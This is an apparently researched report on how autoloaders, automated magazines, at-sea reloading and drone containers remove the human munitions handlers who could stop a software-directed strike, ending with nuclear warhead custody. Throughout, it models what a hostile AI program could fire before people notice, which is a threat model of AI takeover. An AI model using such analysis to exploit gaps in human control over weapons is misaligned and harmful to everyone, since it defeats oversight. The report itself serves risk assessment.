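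After the Chosin test, the Navy had hoped to start fielding TRAM in 2026 or 2027, but in 2026 it has produced more plans than results. Its 2027 budget request includes $177.7 million for ship cranes and cargo systems, part of which would pay for a reloading demonstration from USNS Montford Point, a large floating transfer dock. According to TWZ's report on the plan, the Navy still has no real capacity to rearm vertical launchers at sea. Naval News' *U.S. Congress Wants to Review At-Sea VLS Reloading Plans* reports that in June 2026 a House committee drafted a provision asking the Navy to explain its plans and pointed to uncertainty about whether the capability would arrive.

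### Does faster reloading weaken the barrier?

All of these projects try to raise r, the reloading rate, but they still need people to do the reloading. If every handler refuses to work, the rate falls to zero whether it was two cells an hour or six, and the destroyer has only the missiles already in its cells.

It makes more difference if the handlers keep working because they believe their orders are genuine. Suppose someone takes 12 hours to discover that a hostile program is behind a series of strikes, and the ship is already beside its new missiles. The table shows how many cells the handlers could fill before the discovery, assuming that every lift takes half an hour and that the cells have the usual split of 32 forward and 64 aft. The last row also assumes that the new frame can load two canisters in the time a crane takes to load one, which the Navy has not confirmed.

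| Loading method | Time to fill 96 cells | Cells filled in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One canister at a time | 48 hours | 24 |
| Forward and aft at once | 32 hours | 48 |
| Forward and aft at once, with two canisters per lift aft | 16 hours | 72 |

Switching from the slowest method to the fastest would triple the number of missiles that deceived handlers could supply before anyone stopped them. The barrier's value therefore depends on how quickly people notice that something is wrong, and they have less time to notice when handlers work faster.

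Reloading at sea instead of in port probably matters more than the speed of each lift. A destroyer that has emptied its cells must now leave its station and sail to a port, where other people have to prepare the missiles. This can take days, and many people ashore will know about the visit and may ask what the ship has been firing at. A supply ship that meets the destroyer near the fighting would remove much of that delay, but the method tested on Chosin needs the crews of both ships. Either crew could stop the transfer if it had a reason to.

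A fleet that can reload near the fighting has more missiles ready to fire at any given moment during a war, because fewer of its ships are away in port or half-empty on station. Handlers can no longer withhold those missiles, since they are already loaded. In peacetime the change would be small, because a ship that hasn't fired any missiles doesn't need to reload.

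## What have autoloaders and automated magazines replaced?

Gun ammunition is much smaller than the missiles in a destroyer's launch cells, and loading a gun means repeating the same few movements every several seconds. Engineers automated this loading decades ago and have since tried to automate ships' magazines.

If a hostile program takes over the aiming and firing of a hand-loaded gun, it can fire only the round already in the barrel once the person loading it stops. With an autoloader, the program can keep firing until the autoloader is empty. In the earlier formula, the autoloader moves ammunition from the supply that depends on the reloading rate to the stock that is ready to fire.

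### How an autoloader works

Designs vary, but the cycle in a modern tank or howitzer goes roughly like this:

1. The crew or a fire-control computer chooses a type of round. The autoloader's computer holds a list of what is in each slot, which soldiers entered or confirmed when they filled it.
2. The store, often a rotating ring or a moving chain of slots, turns until the right round reaches the exit.
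3. An arm or hoist lifts the round and lines it up with the breech, the open rear end of the barrel.
4. A rammer pushes it in. In a howitzer, the rammer has to wedge the shell firmly enough that it won't slide back when the barrel points upwards.
5. A howitzer's autoloader then adds propellant charges behind the shell, using more of them for a longer range. Many tank rounds come with the propellant attached, so they skip this step.
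6. The breech closes and the gun is ready.

Nobody has to touch the ammunition during this cycle, and the only decision comes in the first step.

The French AMX-13 light tank had an autoloader in the early 1950s, fed by two drums of six rounds each. After 12 shots, the crew had to pull back and refill the drums by hand from outside. The Soviet army put an autoloader in a main battle tank, the T-64, in the 1960s, and the later T-72 carries 22 rounds in a ring under the turret floor. American warships had five-inch guns with automatic loading in the 1950s. The Mark 45 gun that many American warships carry today fires from a 20-round drum, which lasts little more than a minute at full rate unless sailors below deck keep filling it.

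### The tank loader

Russian and Chinese tanks usually have autoloaders, while the American military and many other Western forces have avoided them, according to Trevithick (2026), in *M1E3 Next-Gen Abrams Tank Production Could Begin Next Year*. The US Army now plans to use one in the M1E3, the next version of its Abrams tank, and showed an early prototype at a Detroit motor show in January 2026. Today's Abrams has a commander, a gunner, a driver and a loader. In the M1E3, the autoloader replaces the loader and the other three move into the front of the hull, leaving no crew in the turret.

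The tank is not in regular service yet. Trevithick reported in March that the Army hoped to give prototypes to ordinary units by early autumn and to start production within about 12 months. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's M-1E3 Abrams Tank Modernization Program* (2025) relays an Army warning that fitting an autoloader may take additional time because of development problems.

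If the M1E3 replaces the Abrams, it would eliminate a fairly modest number of loaders' posts. The Congressional Research Service counts 16 armoured brigades, including those of the National Guard, with 87 Abrams tanks each. That makes 1,392 tanks, and the same number of loaders' posts if the Army replaces every tank, which it may not do.

A tank loader is a weak check on a bad order, because the commander calls for a type of round and the loader has a few seconds to supply it, often without seeing the target. But the gun cannot fire a second time until the loader reloads it, regardless of what the loader knows. The M1E3's autoloader removes this physical limit. The commander and gunner would presumably notice at once if the gun began firing by itself, but they would have to intervene to stop it, whereas a loader can stop the gun by not reloading it.

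The Army's chief of staff has described the new M1E3 tanks as completely software-driven, and *US Army unveils early Abrams prototype at North American International Auto Show* (John, 2026) highlights digital controls and a design that allows rapid software updates. More of what happens between the crew's decision and the shot will therefore pass through code, but neither description means that a program can fire the gun without the crew.

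### Howitzers that load themselves

South Korea's K9, a widely exported tracked 155 mm howitzer made by Hanwha, has a crew of five in its current versions. Cazalet reported in *DSEI 2021* that Hanwha expected the next version, the K9A2, to need about three, and that one of its engineers said full automation had raised the rate of fire from six rounds a minute to nine. Output per crew member would therefore rise from 1.2 rounds a minute to about three.

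These are the maker's figures, and the comparison slightly overstates the K9A2's improvement. Armada International's *AUSA* lists the existing K9A1 at six to eight rounds a minute for three minutes and describes its loading as already automatic. The K9A2 seems to complete the automation that earlier models had partly achieved. It fires only one more round a minute than the K9A1's best rate, so the reduction in crew is the more significant change.

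Cazalet also reports that the K9A2 will aim itself at targets assigned by a command-and-control system. If soldiers had to load the gun by hand, a hostile program could aim it but would still need them to load it. Because the gun also loads itself, a target entered on a distant computer can make it ready to fire without physical work by anyone in the vehicle. The crew's only remaining role is to authorise the shot or intervene. For the 2030s, Hanwha plans a K9A3 that could drive and operate autonomously.

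The K9A2 is still in development. Hanwha planned to finish by 2027, and Link-Lenczowski's *Hanwha reveals K9 SPH upgrade plans* reports that the first batch may not arrive until 2033. The company is keeping manual operation as a backup, according to Overt Defense's *AUSA 2024* (2024), so the gun could still fire if the autoloader failed. An army that stopped trusting the autoloader could also use this backup to put people back into the loading cycle, though a crew of three would be slow.

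#### The American order

On 18 August 2026 the US Army chose the K9MH, a wheeled relative of the K9A2, for its Mobile Tactical Cannon program. The US Army's *Army selects Mobile Tactical Cannon prototype system to advance Fires modernization* (2026) describes an order for six prototypes, with an option for 12 more and a total value of up to $263 million. If the trials go well, the K9MH will replace some of the Army's M777s, towed guns that soldiers load by hand. An M777 crew usually has seven or more people, so the switch would reduce the crew by more than the K9A2 does, which is from five to three.

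The first prototype arrived in October (Seck, *US Army gets first mobile cannon to replace M777 howitzer, officials say*, 2026). It now has the American designation XM1776. The X marks equipment still in development or testing, and the Army removes it when it formally adopts the equipment (최, *한화 K9 차륜형 자주포, 美 육군 제식명 'XM1776' 받았다*, 2026). The first guns would go to brigades equipped with Stryker armoured vehicles (The Korea Times, *US Army receives 1st Hanwha-made mobile howitzer system*, 2026). Earlier plans included a possible purchase of up to 500 guns from around fiscal year 2028 (Forecast International, *Hanwha Secures First Major U.S. Army Contract to Supply K9 Howitzer Prototypes*, 2026), but the Army has not decided to buy any beyond the prototypes.

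Hanwha beat four other designs. Elbit America offered the SIGMA with Anduril and Oshkosh, BAE Systems offered an Archer, and Leonardo DRS and KNDS offered a version of the CAESAR. The fourth design was the RCH 155, and Forecast International lists two companies with versions of it. Archer and CAESAR have served in European armies for years. The CAESAR depends more on soldiers standing at the gun. All the other designs load themselves, so the Army was likely to get an autoloader whichever company won.

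Breaking Defense's *Army picks Hanwha’s wheeled K9 for self-propelled howitzer prototypes* recounts a series of failed American howitzer programs, including the Crusader, which was to have an autoloader and a crew of three. The Pentagon cancelled it in 2002, ostensibly over cost. A later program ended in 2024 after its long barrel wore out too quickly. These failures don't suggest that automatic loading was the obstacle, but they are a reason not to assume that the K9MH will reach the troops.

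#### How long 40 rounds last

Published descriptions of the K9MH disagree about how much ammunition it carries. Army Recognition gave 30 rounds after seeing a mock-up in October 2025, but almost every other account gives 40, including *South Korea’s Highly Mobile 155mm Artillery System Wins U.S. Army Howitzer Contract* (Trevithick, 2026) and a later Army Recognition article. Some of the confusion may arise because the wheeled version has a slimmer turret than the tracked one and carries 40 rounds instead of 48 (Link-Lenczowski). The figure of 30 probably describes an earlier configuration or is a mistake, so 40 is the better number.

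At nine rounds a minute, 40 rounds last just under four and a half minutes. NextGen Defense reports trials with a shot about every 7.5 seconds, or eight a minute, and at that rate 40 rounds would last five minutes. Six guns could fire 240 shells in that time.

In practice the stock would often last longer, because firing at full rate heats the barrel quickly and crews slow down to protect it. But the charges could run out before the shells. *Hanwha's wheeled K9MH 155/52 howitzer selected by the US Army* (Molinelli, 2026) lists 192 propellant charges for the gun, fewer than five per shell. Guns of this kind typically use five or six for their longest shots. At six per shot, the K9MH would run out of charges after 32 shots.

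### A warehouse inside an aircraft carrier

The two British Queen Elizabeth-class aircraft carriers have an automated magazine for the bombs and missiles of their aircraft. Its makers borrowed the idea from commercial warehouses. It works with pallets instead of single rounds:

1. Handlers put munitions on a pallet, which has an electronic tag with details of how to store, lift and deliver it.
2. An operator at a central console calls for a pallet.
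3. A powered carrier called a mole moves under remote control along a fixed track to the pallet and lifts it. Some moles travel forward and aft, and others from side to side.
4. One mole hands the pallet to another where the tracks change direction, until it reaches a lift.
5. The lift takes it to a preparation area or the hangar, where technicians get the weapons ready.
6. A second set of lifts carries the finished weapons to the flight deck, and people wheel them to the aircraft on trolleys.

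The system has 56 moles, and nobody works inside the magazines while the moles are moving. According to the British Institution of Mechanical Engineers (IMechE), staff are needed only where munitions go into storage or come out for use. A UK Defence Journal reporter who toured HMS Queen Elizabeth compared the system to a medium supermarket in size.

RUSI's *The Queen Elizabeth Class*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, says that the system cut the number of people needed from 150 to around 50. The Royal Navy wanted this because it was trying to run a ship three times the size of its predecessor with about the same crew. RUSI also gives a planned peak of around 70 sorties a day. At that rate, if the two staffing figures cover the whole workforce and each person works one 12-hour shift a day, labour falls from about 26 person-hours per sortie to about nine.

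However, fifty is a design figure. RUSI published it in 2014, three years before HMS Queen Elizabeth first went to sea, so it can't reflect experience of running the ship. There is less evidence from service. In 2019, armourers on board fully loaded an F-35 with weapons for the first time, using inert bombs and missiles. The Royal Navy's *F-35 fully loaded for first time on HMS Queen Elizabeth* (2019) confirms the division of labour, with machines bringing the pallets up and technicians preparing the weapons and fitting them to the aircraft. In August 2025, HMS Prince of Wales took on ammunition from an American supply ship while its aircraft were flying. According to the Royal Navy's *HMS Prince of Wales takes on ammunition and supplies* (2025), this was the first time since 2021 that either carrier had taken on ammunition or stores at sea.

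The Navy did not give the number of handlers or a record of breakdowns on either occasion. Four years without an ammunition transfer at sea also suggests that the ships have not yet had to empty and refill their magazines at close to a wartime pace. It's reasonable to believe the machinery works and needs far fewer people, but the reduction to fifty is still a forecast.

Hostile software could do less damage through this magazine than through a gun's autoloader. A program that controlled the consoles could bring up the wrong pallet with nobody in the magazine to notice. But the pallet stops in a room where technicians would have to prepare the bombs before anyone could load them onto an aircraft. British shipbuilders may automate more of the handling. The designers described an electric system for the Type 26 frigate with the option of no manual handling, even in rough seas (Hibbert, in *Handle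 with care*).

#### The Zumwalt's guns

The three American Zumwalt-class destroyers, each with two 155 mm guns, went furthest in connecting a magazine directly to a gun. Sailors stored the ammunition on pallets, and machinery moved it from the magazine to the gun without human help, according to RUSI. A program that controlled the ship's weapons would have had the whole magazine of several hundred shells ready to fire, instead of the 20 in a Mark 45's drum.

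The most automated gun magazine on any warship failed because it never had a proper supply of ammunition, not because of its machinery. The guns fired a special long-range guided shell, and the price per shell rose to around $800,000 when the Navy cut its order of ships from 32 to three. The Navy cancelled the shells in 2016 and never bought a substitute. It has since begun removing the guns to make room for hypersonic missiles.

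### Who fills the machine?

Autoloaders and automated magazines start out empty. In the K9 family, a separate armoured vehicle, the K10, refills the howitzer. It carries roughly 100 shells and passes them across on a conveyor, so soldiers don't have to stand in the open lifting shells that weigh about 100 pounds each. Trevithick reports that the K10 can also refill the wheeled K9MH in the field. One K10 load can fill a K9MH two and a half times.

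The howitzer and the K10 have automated the last two times a shell is moved, but the earlier handling is much as it was. Factories generally ship artillery shells on pallets, without fuzes and with a lifting plug in the nose. Before a shell can go into an autoloader, somebody has to unpack it, take out the plug and screw in a fuze. Soldiers usually do this at an ammunition point behind the guns, working by hand and with cranes and forklifts.

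#### Ground robots in Ukraine

Machines have also begun to take over transport to the front, and Ukraine has gone further than armies that are only testing them. Small Russian drones have made the area near the front too dangerous for ordinary trucks to supply, so Ukrainian brigades send ground robots instead. In October 2026 the robots completed a record 31,398 missions, up from 7,511 in January, according to Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. That is about 1,000 a day.

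The great majority of the missions were simple supply runs. The Defence Ministry's total also covers casualty evacuation, minelaying and attacks, and it doesn't show how many of the robots carried ammunition. Units earn points for each mission they log and can spend them on equipment, which gives them a reason to overcount, but the growth is too large for overcounting alone to explain. UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots* reports that Ukraine ordered more than 22,000 ground robots in the first seven months of the year. One battalion commander said robots handled about 80% of the Third Army Corps' front-line logistics, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026).

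The robots are also covering longer distances. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's New Battlefield Robot Drove, Swam and Hauled Ammo for 40 Km* describes an amphibious model that carried ammunition and other supplies 40 kilometres over land and water on its first mission. Operators normally drive these machines remotely, but that is starting to change. Katola (2026) reports in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* that a manufacturer says its AI did the driving on a 17-hour front-line route.

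Most of these robots are low carts on wheels or tracks, without mechanical arms. Soldiers put the ammunition on at the start of the trip and take it off at the end, and the robots don't load it into weapons. They have replaced the driver, and often the people who would have carried boxes on foot for the last few kilometres, which has probably saved many lives.

Human labour can also return when the machines are destroyed. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 and that the losses have forced Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs again (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The Ukrainian General Staff's tally is lower, at 3,213 since 2022, so the 4,000 may be too high. The reported effect on Russian supply is plausible even so, because an army that runs out of robots still has to get ammunition to its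 guns.

### How much of the work has gone?

The rough estimate below compares the work that has disappeared with the work that remains for 40 howitzer shells. The firing times are based on the K9 family's crews and rates of fire. The figure of two person-minutes per shell for unpacking, fuzing and loading onto a resupply vehicle is a guess.

| Work on 40 shells | Crew of five, six rounds a minute | Crew of three, nine rounds a minute |
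|---|---|---|
| Preparation behind the gun | 80 person-minutes | 80 person-minutes |
| Loading and firing | 33 person-minutes | 13 person-minutes |
| **Total** | **113 person-minutes** | **93 person-minutes** |

The autoloader saves 60% of the labour at the gun but only about 18% of the total. If preparation takes one person-minute per shell, the total saving rises to 27%, and if it takes three, it falls to 13%. Driving the shells to the front would add work that the autoloader does not reduce. Armies still have a good reason to buy autoloaders, because the people they replace are the ones closest to enemy fire, and a howitzer needs its whole crew all day even though it shoots for only a few minutes.

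The reductions look larger when counted in posts. Automation removes one in four crew posts from the tank, two in five from the K9 and, if the forecast is right, two in three handler posts from the carrier's magazine. Some of those people may move to other jobs, because a vehicle with a smaller crew still needs guarding and repair, and its autoloader needs maintenance.

For a software-directed strike, where people still handle munitions matters more than how much handling they do. Handlers at an ammunition point cannot stop a howitzer from firing the 40 shells already inside it, and they know less about the firing than the old gun crew did. A soldier loading a howitzer by hand at least hears the fire orders and can tell that the gun is shooting, whereas someone fuzing shells several kilometres away sees only a request for more. If a hostile program emptied six K9MHs in five minutes, the handlers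 would then receive an order for 240 shells, which is an ordinary day's work in wartime.

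## Can drones be stored, launched and rearmed without people?

With small attack drones, unlike howitzer shells, the person who fits the explosive often works beside the person who aims the weapon, and may be the same person. In August 2026, American soldiers and marines in South Korea trained with the Archer Strike, an attack drone made by the American company Neros. Poole (2026) reports in *2ID/RUCD Soldiers Conduct First Attack Drone Live Fire in South Korea* that they prepared payload carriers with C4, a plastic explosive, then practised flying and targeting with them. Sampson writes in Military Times that the drone is small enough to carry in one hand and that the division had never used live explosives with it before.

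The Archer is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which an operator steers by watching live video from its camera. Stars and Stripes (2026) gives its range as about 15½ miles. An operator can steer only one drone this way at a time, so 50 simultaneous strikes would take 50 operators. Unlike a bomb loader, the operator normally sees the target before the drone hits it.

In most units, soldiers still prepare drones' batteries, fit payloads, clear the launch area and recover the aircraft, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. DARPA Eyes Autonomous Drone Containers for Sustained GPS-Denied Warfare Operations*. The article also reports that the US Army wants at least a million drones within two to three years. Preparing and flying each of them by hand would take a lot of people, which explains much of the military's interest in automation.

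None of these accounts gives the time it takes to arm one drone. As a guess, suppose it takes two people five minutes, or ten person-minutes. At the rate in the older Air Force account, building a GBU-38, a far larger weapon, takes about 80 person-minutes. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 small drones after the second round of its Drone Dominance competition (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). If all of them carried explosives, arming them would take 10,000 person-hours, or just over eight days for 100 people working 12-hour shifts. Even if arming a drone takes several times longer than this guess, doing it by hand limits the number of small drones a force can use far less than loading limits the number of bombs an air force can drop.

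Engineers are making it even easier for people to arm drones. Barth (2026), in *Drone Dominance 'R' Us*, describes a set of US Army warheads that snap onto an electronic safe-and-arm device, which keeps the explosive from going off too early. The device detects which warhead is attached, adjusts its safety settings and displays prompts in the operator's goggles to guide them through arming. In November 2026 the company Vector introduced a kit that combines a drone, a safe-and-arm device and a remote control (Terrill, 2026, *Vector introduces ready-to-go one-way attack drone*). The Drone Dominance Program encourages suppliers to design explosive payloads that fit drones from many manufacturers.

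In the Army's design, a person still attaches the warhead. But a standard connection that a tired soldier can use quickly would probably suit a robot too, since the robot would have to learn only one movement.

### What drone containers can already do

A manufacturer that calls a drone container autonomous may mean that it can do one or more of four things: launch drones, recover them after a flight, recharge or refuel them, and fit them with new explosives. People often confuse these abilities. A drone that returns, recharges and takes off again can watch a road for days, but if it has already dropped its only bomb, it can't attack again until a person or machine loads another.

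Most military drone containers only launch drones. In 2024 the German company Rheinmetall unveiled one that holds 126 one-way attack drones from the Israeli firm UVision, and UVision showed a very similar design of its own. *Hunt For Container Launchers Packed With Drones Kicked-Off By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026) also mentions a Japanese concept for 48 drones and notes that Iran and other countries have used truck-mounted launchers of this general type for years.

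Rheinmetall has since built a container for 18 of its own FV-014 drones, which take off with the help of a rocket (Sprenger, *Rheinmetall pitches shipping container that can spit out swarms of attack drones*, June 2026). In August, the company launched an armed FV-014 from a moving truck. Each drone carries a warhead of about six kilograms, according to TechRadar's *German arms maker straps 18 kamikaze drones to a single moving truck*. These containers do not need to recover one-way drones, but after the last launch they stay empty until handlers refill them.

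DZYNE, an American company, says the smaller version of its BlitzBox container holds 16 drones on rails, ready to launch, and that it is developing one for up to 100. Altman and Trevithick (2026) report in *BlitzBox Packs 100 Weaponized Drones Into An Unassuming Container* that the company has already operated a BlitzBox from far away by satellite. A user assigns drones to a mission, perhaps 30 at once, instead of flying them. Routes are loaded onto the drones before take-off, and software spaces out the launches to avoid collisions. One payload option is a two-pound warhead, and changing payloads takes no special tools.

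DZYNE suggests keeping reloads for the BlitzBox in a separate container, where users would fetch them. So the BlitzBox needs people again after its first 16 or 100 launches, much as a destroyer does after emptying its launch cells. It isn't clear whether any branch of the American military has bought one.

Truck-mounted cabinets from the British vehicle maker Supacat store up to 18 drones and keep them charged. Someone in the cab presses a button to release a surveillance or strike drone. The company's account in Forces News' *Coyote's drone vending machine launches surveillance and strike UAVs* doesn't cover anything after take-off, including how the drones are recovered.

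Civilian companies are ahead on reuse. The Chinese manufacturer DJI and others sell docks from which a drone can take off, land and recharge, though most docks hold only one. In 2025 DAMODA, a Chinese company that stages light shows, introduced a container that launches, recovers and recharges thousands of small drones when someone presses a button. Those drones follow a script close to the container and would make poor weapons without a great deal of extra work, but the container shows that machines can prepare thousands of drones to fly again if they need only electricity. Recharging requires only a good electrical contact, whereas rearming would require a machine to store, pick up and attach an explosive, and to keep it safe if something jammed.

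Some American firms are adapting reusable drones to rougher conditions. DefenseScoop (2025) describes a mobile dock from Valinor that can launch and recover drones on uneven ground. Target Arm has a $2 million Army contract for equipment that would launch and recover drones from vehicles moving at more than 65 miles an hour. Some of the drones could be armed, according to Defense Advancement's *Target Arm Lands $2M Army Contract for Arsenal-Modular Mission Payload*.

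The table lists what each maker or reporter has described. "Not reported" may mean either that a system lacks an ability or that nobody has mentioned it.

| System | Launches | Recovers | Recharges | Fits new explosives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rheinmetall and UVision containers | Yes | No | Not reported | Not reported |
| DZYNE BlitzBox | Yes | No | Not reported | No, reloads are separate |
| Supacat cabinets | Yes | Not reported | Yes, in storage | Not reported |
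| Commercial docks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| DAMODA light-show container | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Valinor mobile dock | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Target Arm vehicle system | Planned | Planned | Not reported | Not reported |

### Does "refit" include explosives?

Two Pentagon agencies asked industry for more capable containers in 2026. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which adapts commercial technology for military use, published its request in early February. The DIU complained that people have to launch, recover and refit each drone directly, which ties one operator to one aircraft. It wanted a container that does all of this automatically, can stay dormant for a time and launches drones on command, ideally with a crew of no more than two. Companies had until 17 February to respond, and their systems had to be ready to demonstrate within 90 days of an award, according to Savage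 (2026), in *US DIU calls for autonomous drone delivery system*.

The long passages Trevithick quotes from the request do not define "refit". If the word includes loading explosives, DIU was asking for a machine that could attack, recover its drones, rearm them and attack again without the crew touching anything. There is some support for that reading, because the soldiers whose work DIU wants to automate fit payloads by hand, and UAS Vision's *Defense Innovation Unit Wants Containerised Autonomous Drone Delivery Systems* lists "kinetic" missions, meaning physical attacks, among the uses.

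There is stronger evidence that the request did not involve munitions, and DIU most likely had batteries in mind, and perhaps a change of sensor. DroneXL (2026) describes it as a request for a box that recharges drones, and in May Trevithick wrote that it had dealt purely with launch and recovery. Storing loose warheads next to charging batteries would also raise serious safety problems, which DIU would probably have mentioned. A company could satisfy the request without automating any work on explosives.

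At ten person-minutes per drone, the two crew members set as the target could arm 12 drones an hour. If a container had 40 reusable drones that each returned for a new bomb every hour, arming them by hand would take almost seven people. A force that wants 40 strikes an hour from a crew of two must therefore either automate the arming or use one-way drones that somebody armed earlier, an option that is already available.

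DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, went further in a request published on 15 April, with a deadline of 15 May (DARPA, 2026). It asked whether industry could build fully autonomous containers that support up to 500 drones for several days in places without GPS. The request allows for drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds. According to *Drone Swarms Packed Into Unassuming Containers Sought By DARPA* (Trevithick, 2026), the containers would handle launch, "sustainment/swap-out" and recovery.

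"Swap-out" probably means replacing a drone that is low on power with a fresh one, so that enough of them stay in the air, though it could conceivably mean exchanging a used weapon for a new one. DARPA's more detailed list covers storage, recharging or refuelling, internal logistics, and checks before and after flights, but it doesn't mention fitting explosives. The agency also asked container makers to fill in a table of technical data. A machine-written summary in Sweetspot's *RFI-DARPA-SN-26-33* (2026) includes launch and recovery rates, power and fuel types among the table's entries, but no rearming rate. This omission is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

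Some of the 500 drones would probably carry explosives. Army Recognition expects a mixture of sensor, jamming, relay and strike drones, and compares the container to a robotic magazine and maintenance cell. If 100 of the drones were one-way attack drones, the other 400 could keep flying for days without people, but after 100 attacks the force would have no strike drones left until handlers brought more.

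#### Contracts and tests since then

DIU chose six companies, including Valinor, to demonstrate their systems by October. Defense Daily's *DIU Selects Six Vendors To Demonstrate Containerized Drone Launch And Recovery* describes the task as launching and recovering several drones with minimal personnel. A July statement from Tesseract Ventures, another of the six, lists refitting among the project's requirements, but its description of the company's own platform mentions deployment, launch, recovery and management, not refitting. The full statement, published in Soldier Systems Daily's *Tesseract Ventures Selected by Defense Innovation Unit* (2026), also says that successful prototypes may go into production without another competition.

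DIU does not appear to have published results by early December. DARPA requested only information, so it is not committed to buying anything, although the replies are supposed to shape a new program.

The US Army tested a launch with live munitions in Germany on 12 November 2026. An uncrewed ground vehicle drove out of a 20-foot shipping container and launched 18 drones, which then attacked a target on the range. Łysoń (2026), in *Mieści się w kontenerze i wypuszcza rój dronów*, points out that the Army called the attack autonomous without explaining whether the drones cooperated or each followed a plan prepared in advance. The Army also gave no figure for how quickly soldiers could get the system ready for a second attack, which would require handlers again.

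### How close is automatic rearming?

A payload system called DROPS is the nearest thing to a rearming machine. Its maker says it lets a drone of any size pick up, release and retrieve payloads without human help, and that a drone could exchange a cargo pod for weapons. The promotional text in Soldier Systems Daily also describes a possible use in which drones move mines around a field so that no soldier has to handle them. If DROPS works as advertised, a drone could land beside a row of prepared weapons and collect one.

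This is a manufacturer's description and cites no test with live explosives, but the mechanical part is believable. For a master's project at Kaunas University of Technology in Lithuania, a student designed a station that automatically loads cargo onto military drones (Maciejauskis (2026), in *Design of Station for Autonomous Cargo Handling of Military UAVs*). Picking up a small package of known shape in a known place is much easier than what robotic bomb loaders must do on a flightline.

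Safety is probably the harder problem. A drone may come back with a bomb that failed to release or a fuze that has already armed, and a person would normally keep everyone away while a specialist dealt with it. A container would have to recognise the fault and keep the drone away from its other munitions. In a separate request, for drones that fly from uncrewed boats, the Defense Innovation Unit asks that expendable munitions be able to abort a mission reliably, so that they don't leave unexploded weapons behind. It asks for safe recovery with minimal human help only for drones designed to return.

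Armies may also have little reason to automate rearming. A container with 20 reusable drones, 80 spare bombs and a robot to fit them can make about 100 attacks before people have to restock it, and so can a container with 100 one-way drones. The first may be cheaper to use if its drones survive, but the second is simpler and can launch everything at once. Both designs enlarge the loaded stock in the earlier formula rather than speeding up its replacement.

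Automatic rearming would therefore be a smaller change than it sounds. It would matter most if machines could also bring new explosives to the container and put them inside. Ukraine's ground robots already cover part of that route, but soldiers load and unload the robots.

### The attack on Russia's air bases

On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine used small drones to attack several air bases deep inside Russia. Ukraine's government said it used 117 drones, each with its own operator, and hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters a few days later that the drones had hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten of them. Analysts studying satellite images also found far fewer wrecks than 41, so the American estimate is probably closer. Even the lower figure is a severe loss, because the aircraft included long-range bombers that Russia no longer builds.

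The drones took off outside Ukraine, from hidden launchers carried on ordinary civilian trucks. People had fitted the explosives and loaded the drones into the launchers in advance. President Zelensky said that the operation took just over a year and a half from the start of planning. On the day, nobody had to stand beside a drone to load or arm it. The launchers opened on a remote command, and operators elsewhere flew the drones to their targets.

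People chose the targets and gave the order, so this was not a software-directed strike, though Ukraine's security service said that software could take over on a planned route if a drone lost its signal. But the handlers would have done the same work beforehand if a program had replaced all 117 operators, because none of that work depends on who or what later gives the command.

Spiderweb is the best-known example of this method. Altman and Trevithick compare it with Israel's attacks from inside Iran in the same month, and Savage notes that Russia has left drones lying dormant near Ukrainian strongholds before using them. Singsit (2026), in *Rheinmetall develops ‘sleeper’ drone strike, a la Spider Web*, compares the German container with Spiderweb. The containers that companies now offer armed forces are a more polished version of what Ukraine improvised.

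They could also reduce the number of operators. Ukraine needed 117 operators for the 117 drones in Spiderweb. If one user can direct 30, as DZYNE suggests for the BlitzBox, four people could manage the same number. This comparison somewhat overstates the BlitzBox's advantage, because its drones mainly fly to preset coordinates, while a Spiderweb operator could steer towards a particular part of an aircraft.

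### One visit from the handlers

Handlers work on a one-way attack drone only once, when they fit the warhead, finish any arming that must be done by hand and close the container. An F-35's ground crew must rearm it after every sortie that uses weapons, so they have repeated chances to refuse. Handlers who have already filled a drone container can't undo that work by staying at home. They would have to go to the container and disable it, and someone would first have to tell them there was a reason to.

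The gap between loading and launch also affects what the loaders know. In the South Korean training, the people handling the explosives worked alongside the drone pilots, and a soldier in that position has a fair chance of noticing that a target makes no sense. People who fill a container may do it before anyone has chosen a target, or even before there is a war. They could be following a proper order when they fill it, months before an improper command to launch.

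Stored drones still need human handlers to maintain them. Łysoń points out that a container needs power, communications, protection and periodic servicing. Supacat's trickle charging keeps batteries charged but doesn't fix a cracked propeller or a damp connector. The US Army hasn't said how long the system it tested in Germany can stay ready. If handlers stopped visiting, the number of working drones would presumably fall over weeks or months. That is too slow to interrupt an attack, but it would matter to a program that tried to keep an arsenal for years.

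How much of the barrier remains therefore depends largely on whether armed forces store their drones armed. On the earlier guess, arming 100 drones would take about 17 person-hours, or just over four hours for a team of four. A brigade that stored its drones and warheads separately would lose half a day at the start of a war, and less if snap-on warheads work as well as the Army hopes. But separate storage would defeat the purpose of a container left in a remote place to launch on command, because someone would have to be there to arm the drones.

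## Which states keep nuclear warheads apart from their launchers?

Some governments store nuclear warheads apart from their launchers, so people must fit them before use. Pakistan appears to store all of its warheads this way, and Israel probably does the same. China and India keep nearly all of theirs separate, although both may have begun to make exceptions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France keep many warheads fitted to missiles and hold others in storage.

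### What a second organisation adds

An ordinary munitions store exists to supply weapons, and its staff are supposed to fill a request quickly if they have the stock. People with custody of a de-mated nuclear warhead have the opposite default. They keep it until the country's leaders tell them to release it. The procedures are secret and differ between states, but the general order is this:

1. The national leadership orders the custody organisation to release warheads. This order is separate from the one that tells a missile unit to launch.
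2. The custodians check the order, take the warheads out of storage and test them.
3. They hand the warheads over to the missile unit or its base.
4. Technicians fit each warhead to its missile and check the connections.
5. The missile unit can now carry out a nuclear launch order.

A hostile program that controlled only the missile unit's command system might be able to fire the missile, but the missile would carry no nuclear warhead.

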